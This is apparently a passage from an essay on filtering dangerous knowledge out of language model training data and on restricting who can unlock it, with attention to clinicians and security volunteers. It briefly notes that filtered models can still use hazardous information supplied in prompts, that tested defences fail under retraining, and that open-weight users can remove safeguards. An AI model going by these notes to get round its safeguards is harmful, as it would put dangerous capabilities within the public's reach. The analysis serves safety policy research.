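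The first half of this argument is sound. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use dangerous information from the prompt, and none of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with text supplied in the prompt. The second half depends on the other safeguards never failing. If somebody tricks a hosted model into cooperating, the developer has another chance to notice when the model has to search for the information rather than recall it from training.

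The argument fails more clearly for open-weight models, because their users can remove those safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only when people can reach the model solely through an interface that the developer monitors. With filtering, users of an open-weight model at least have to rebuild the missing knowledge.

However, that user can also connect the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information with a search tool doesn't need the model, so the model adds little danger. This argument was more convincing when models mostly retrieved single facts. A model that can read hundreds of papers and work out which ones fit together offers much more than a search engine. Filtering probably protects best where the information is hard to find online or depends on experience that nobody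 has written down.

The same limit applies to the restricted database. It can restrict only documents that an ordinary search would not find.

### Who gets access

None of the three designs includes a rule for choosing approved users. O'Brien suggests registration, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* cites the security principle of least privilege, under which people get only the permissions their task requires. Someone still has to judge the task and check that the applicant is telling the truth.

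O'Brien's proposal assumes that a small group of scientists needs the dual-use knowledge, while the risk comes from the general public. That is plausible for altering viruses but not for computer security, where almost every organisation has something to defend. The people who need to understand an attack include volunteers who maintain free software and the only technician at a small hospital. A model developer that requires a letter from a university or a large company will turn many of these people away, while a skilled attacker might steal an approved account.

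Independent clinicians have a similar problem, and often less time. A doctor who sees the first case of an unusual infection needs help that day, so an application that takes two weeks is as bad as a refusal. Black and colleagues note that limiting a model's ability with viruses could also hold back vaccine design, which is most urgent during an epidemic.

A developer that hosts the restored model can cut off an approved user who turns out to be dangerous. But some hospitals will want to run the model on their own machines to keep patients' records private. Once it is on those machines, the developer can't withdraw it, and a single theft could make it public.

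Many developers could not run an approval system. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 95% of frontier language models have a safeguard, compared with 1.4% of other biological AI models. A team that has added no safeguard is unlikely to start checking the credentials of every virologist who asks for access. A shared registry could check credentials for these teams, perhaps building on the registration that some governments already require of laboratories holding dangerous pathogens. This would work well for those laboratories, but it would not cover rural doctors or volunteer programmers.

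Developers can shorten the queue for approval by restoring mistakenly removed text for everyone. A clinician shouldn't need approval to ask about hepatitis just because a filter misclassified a blood study as weapons research. Separate modules would also help. A developer could grant access to clinical virology more freely than to research on making viruses spread, if it can separate the two kinds of text well enough to train a module on each.
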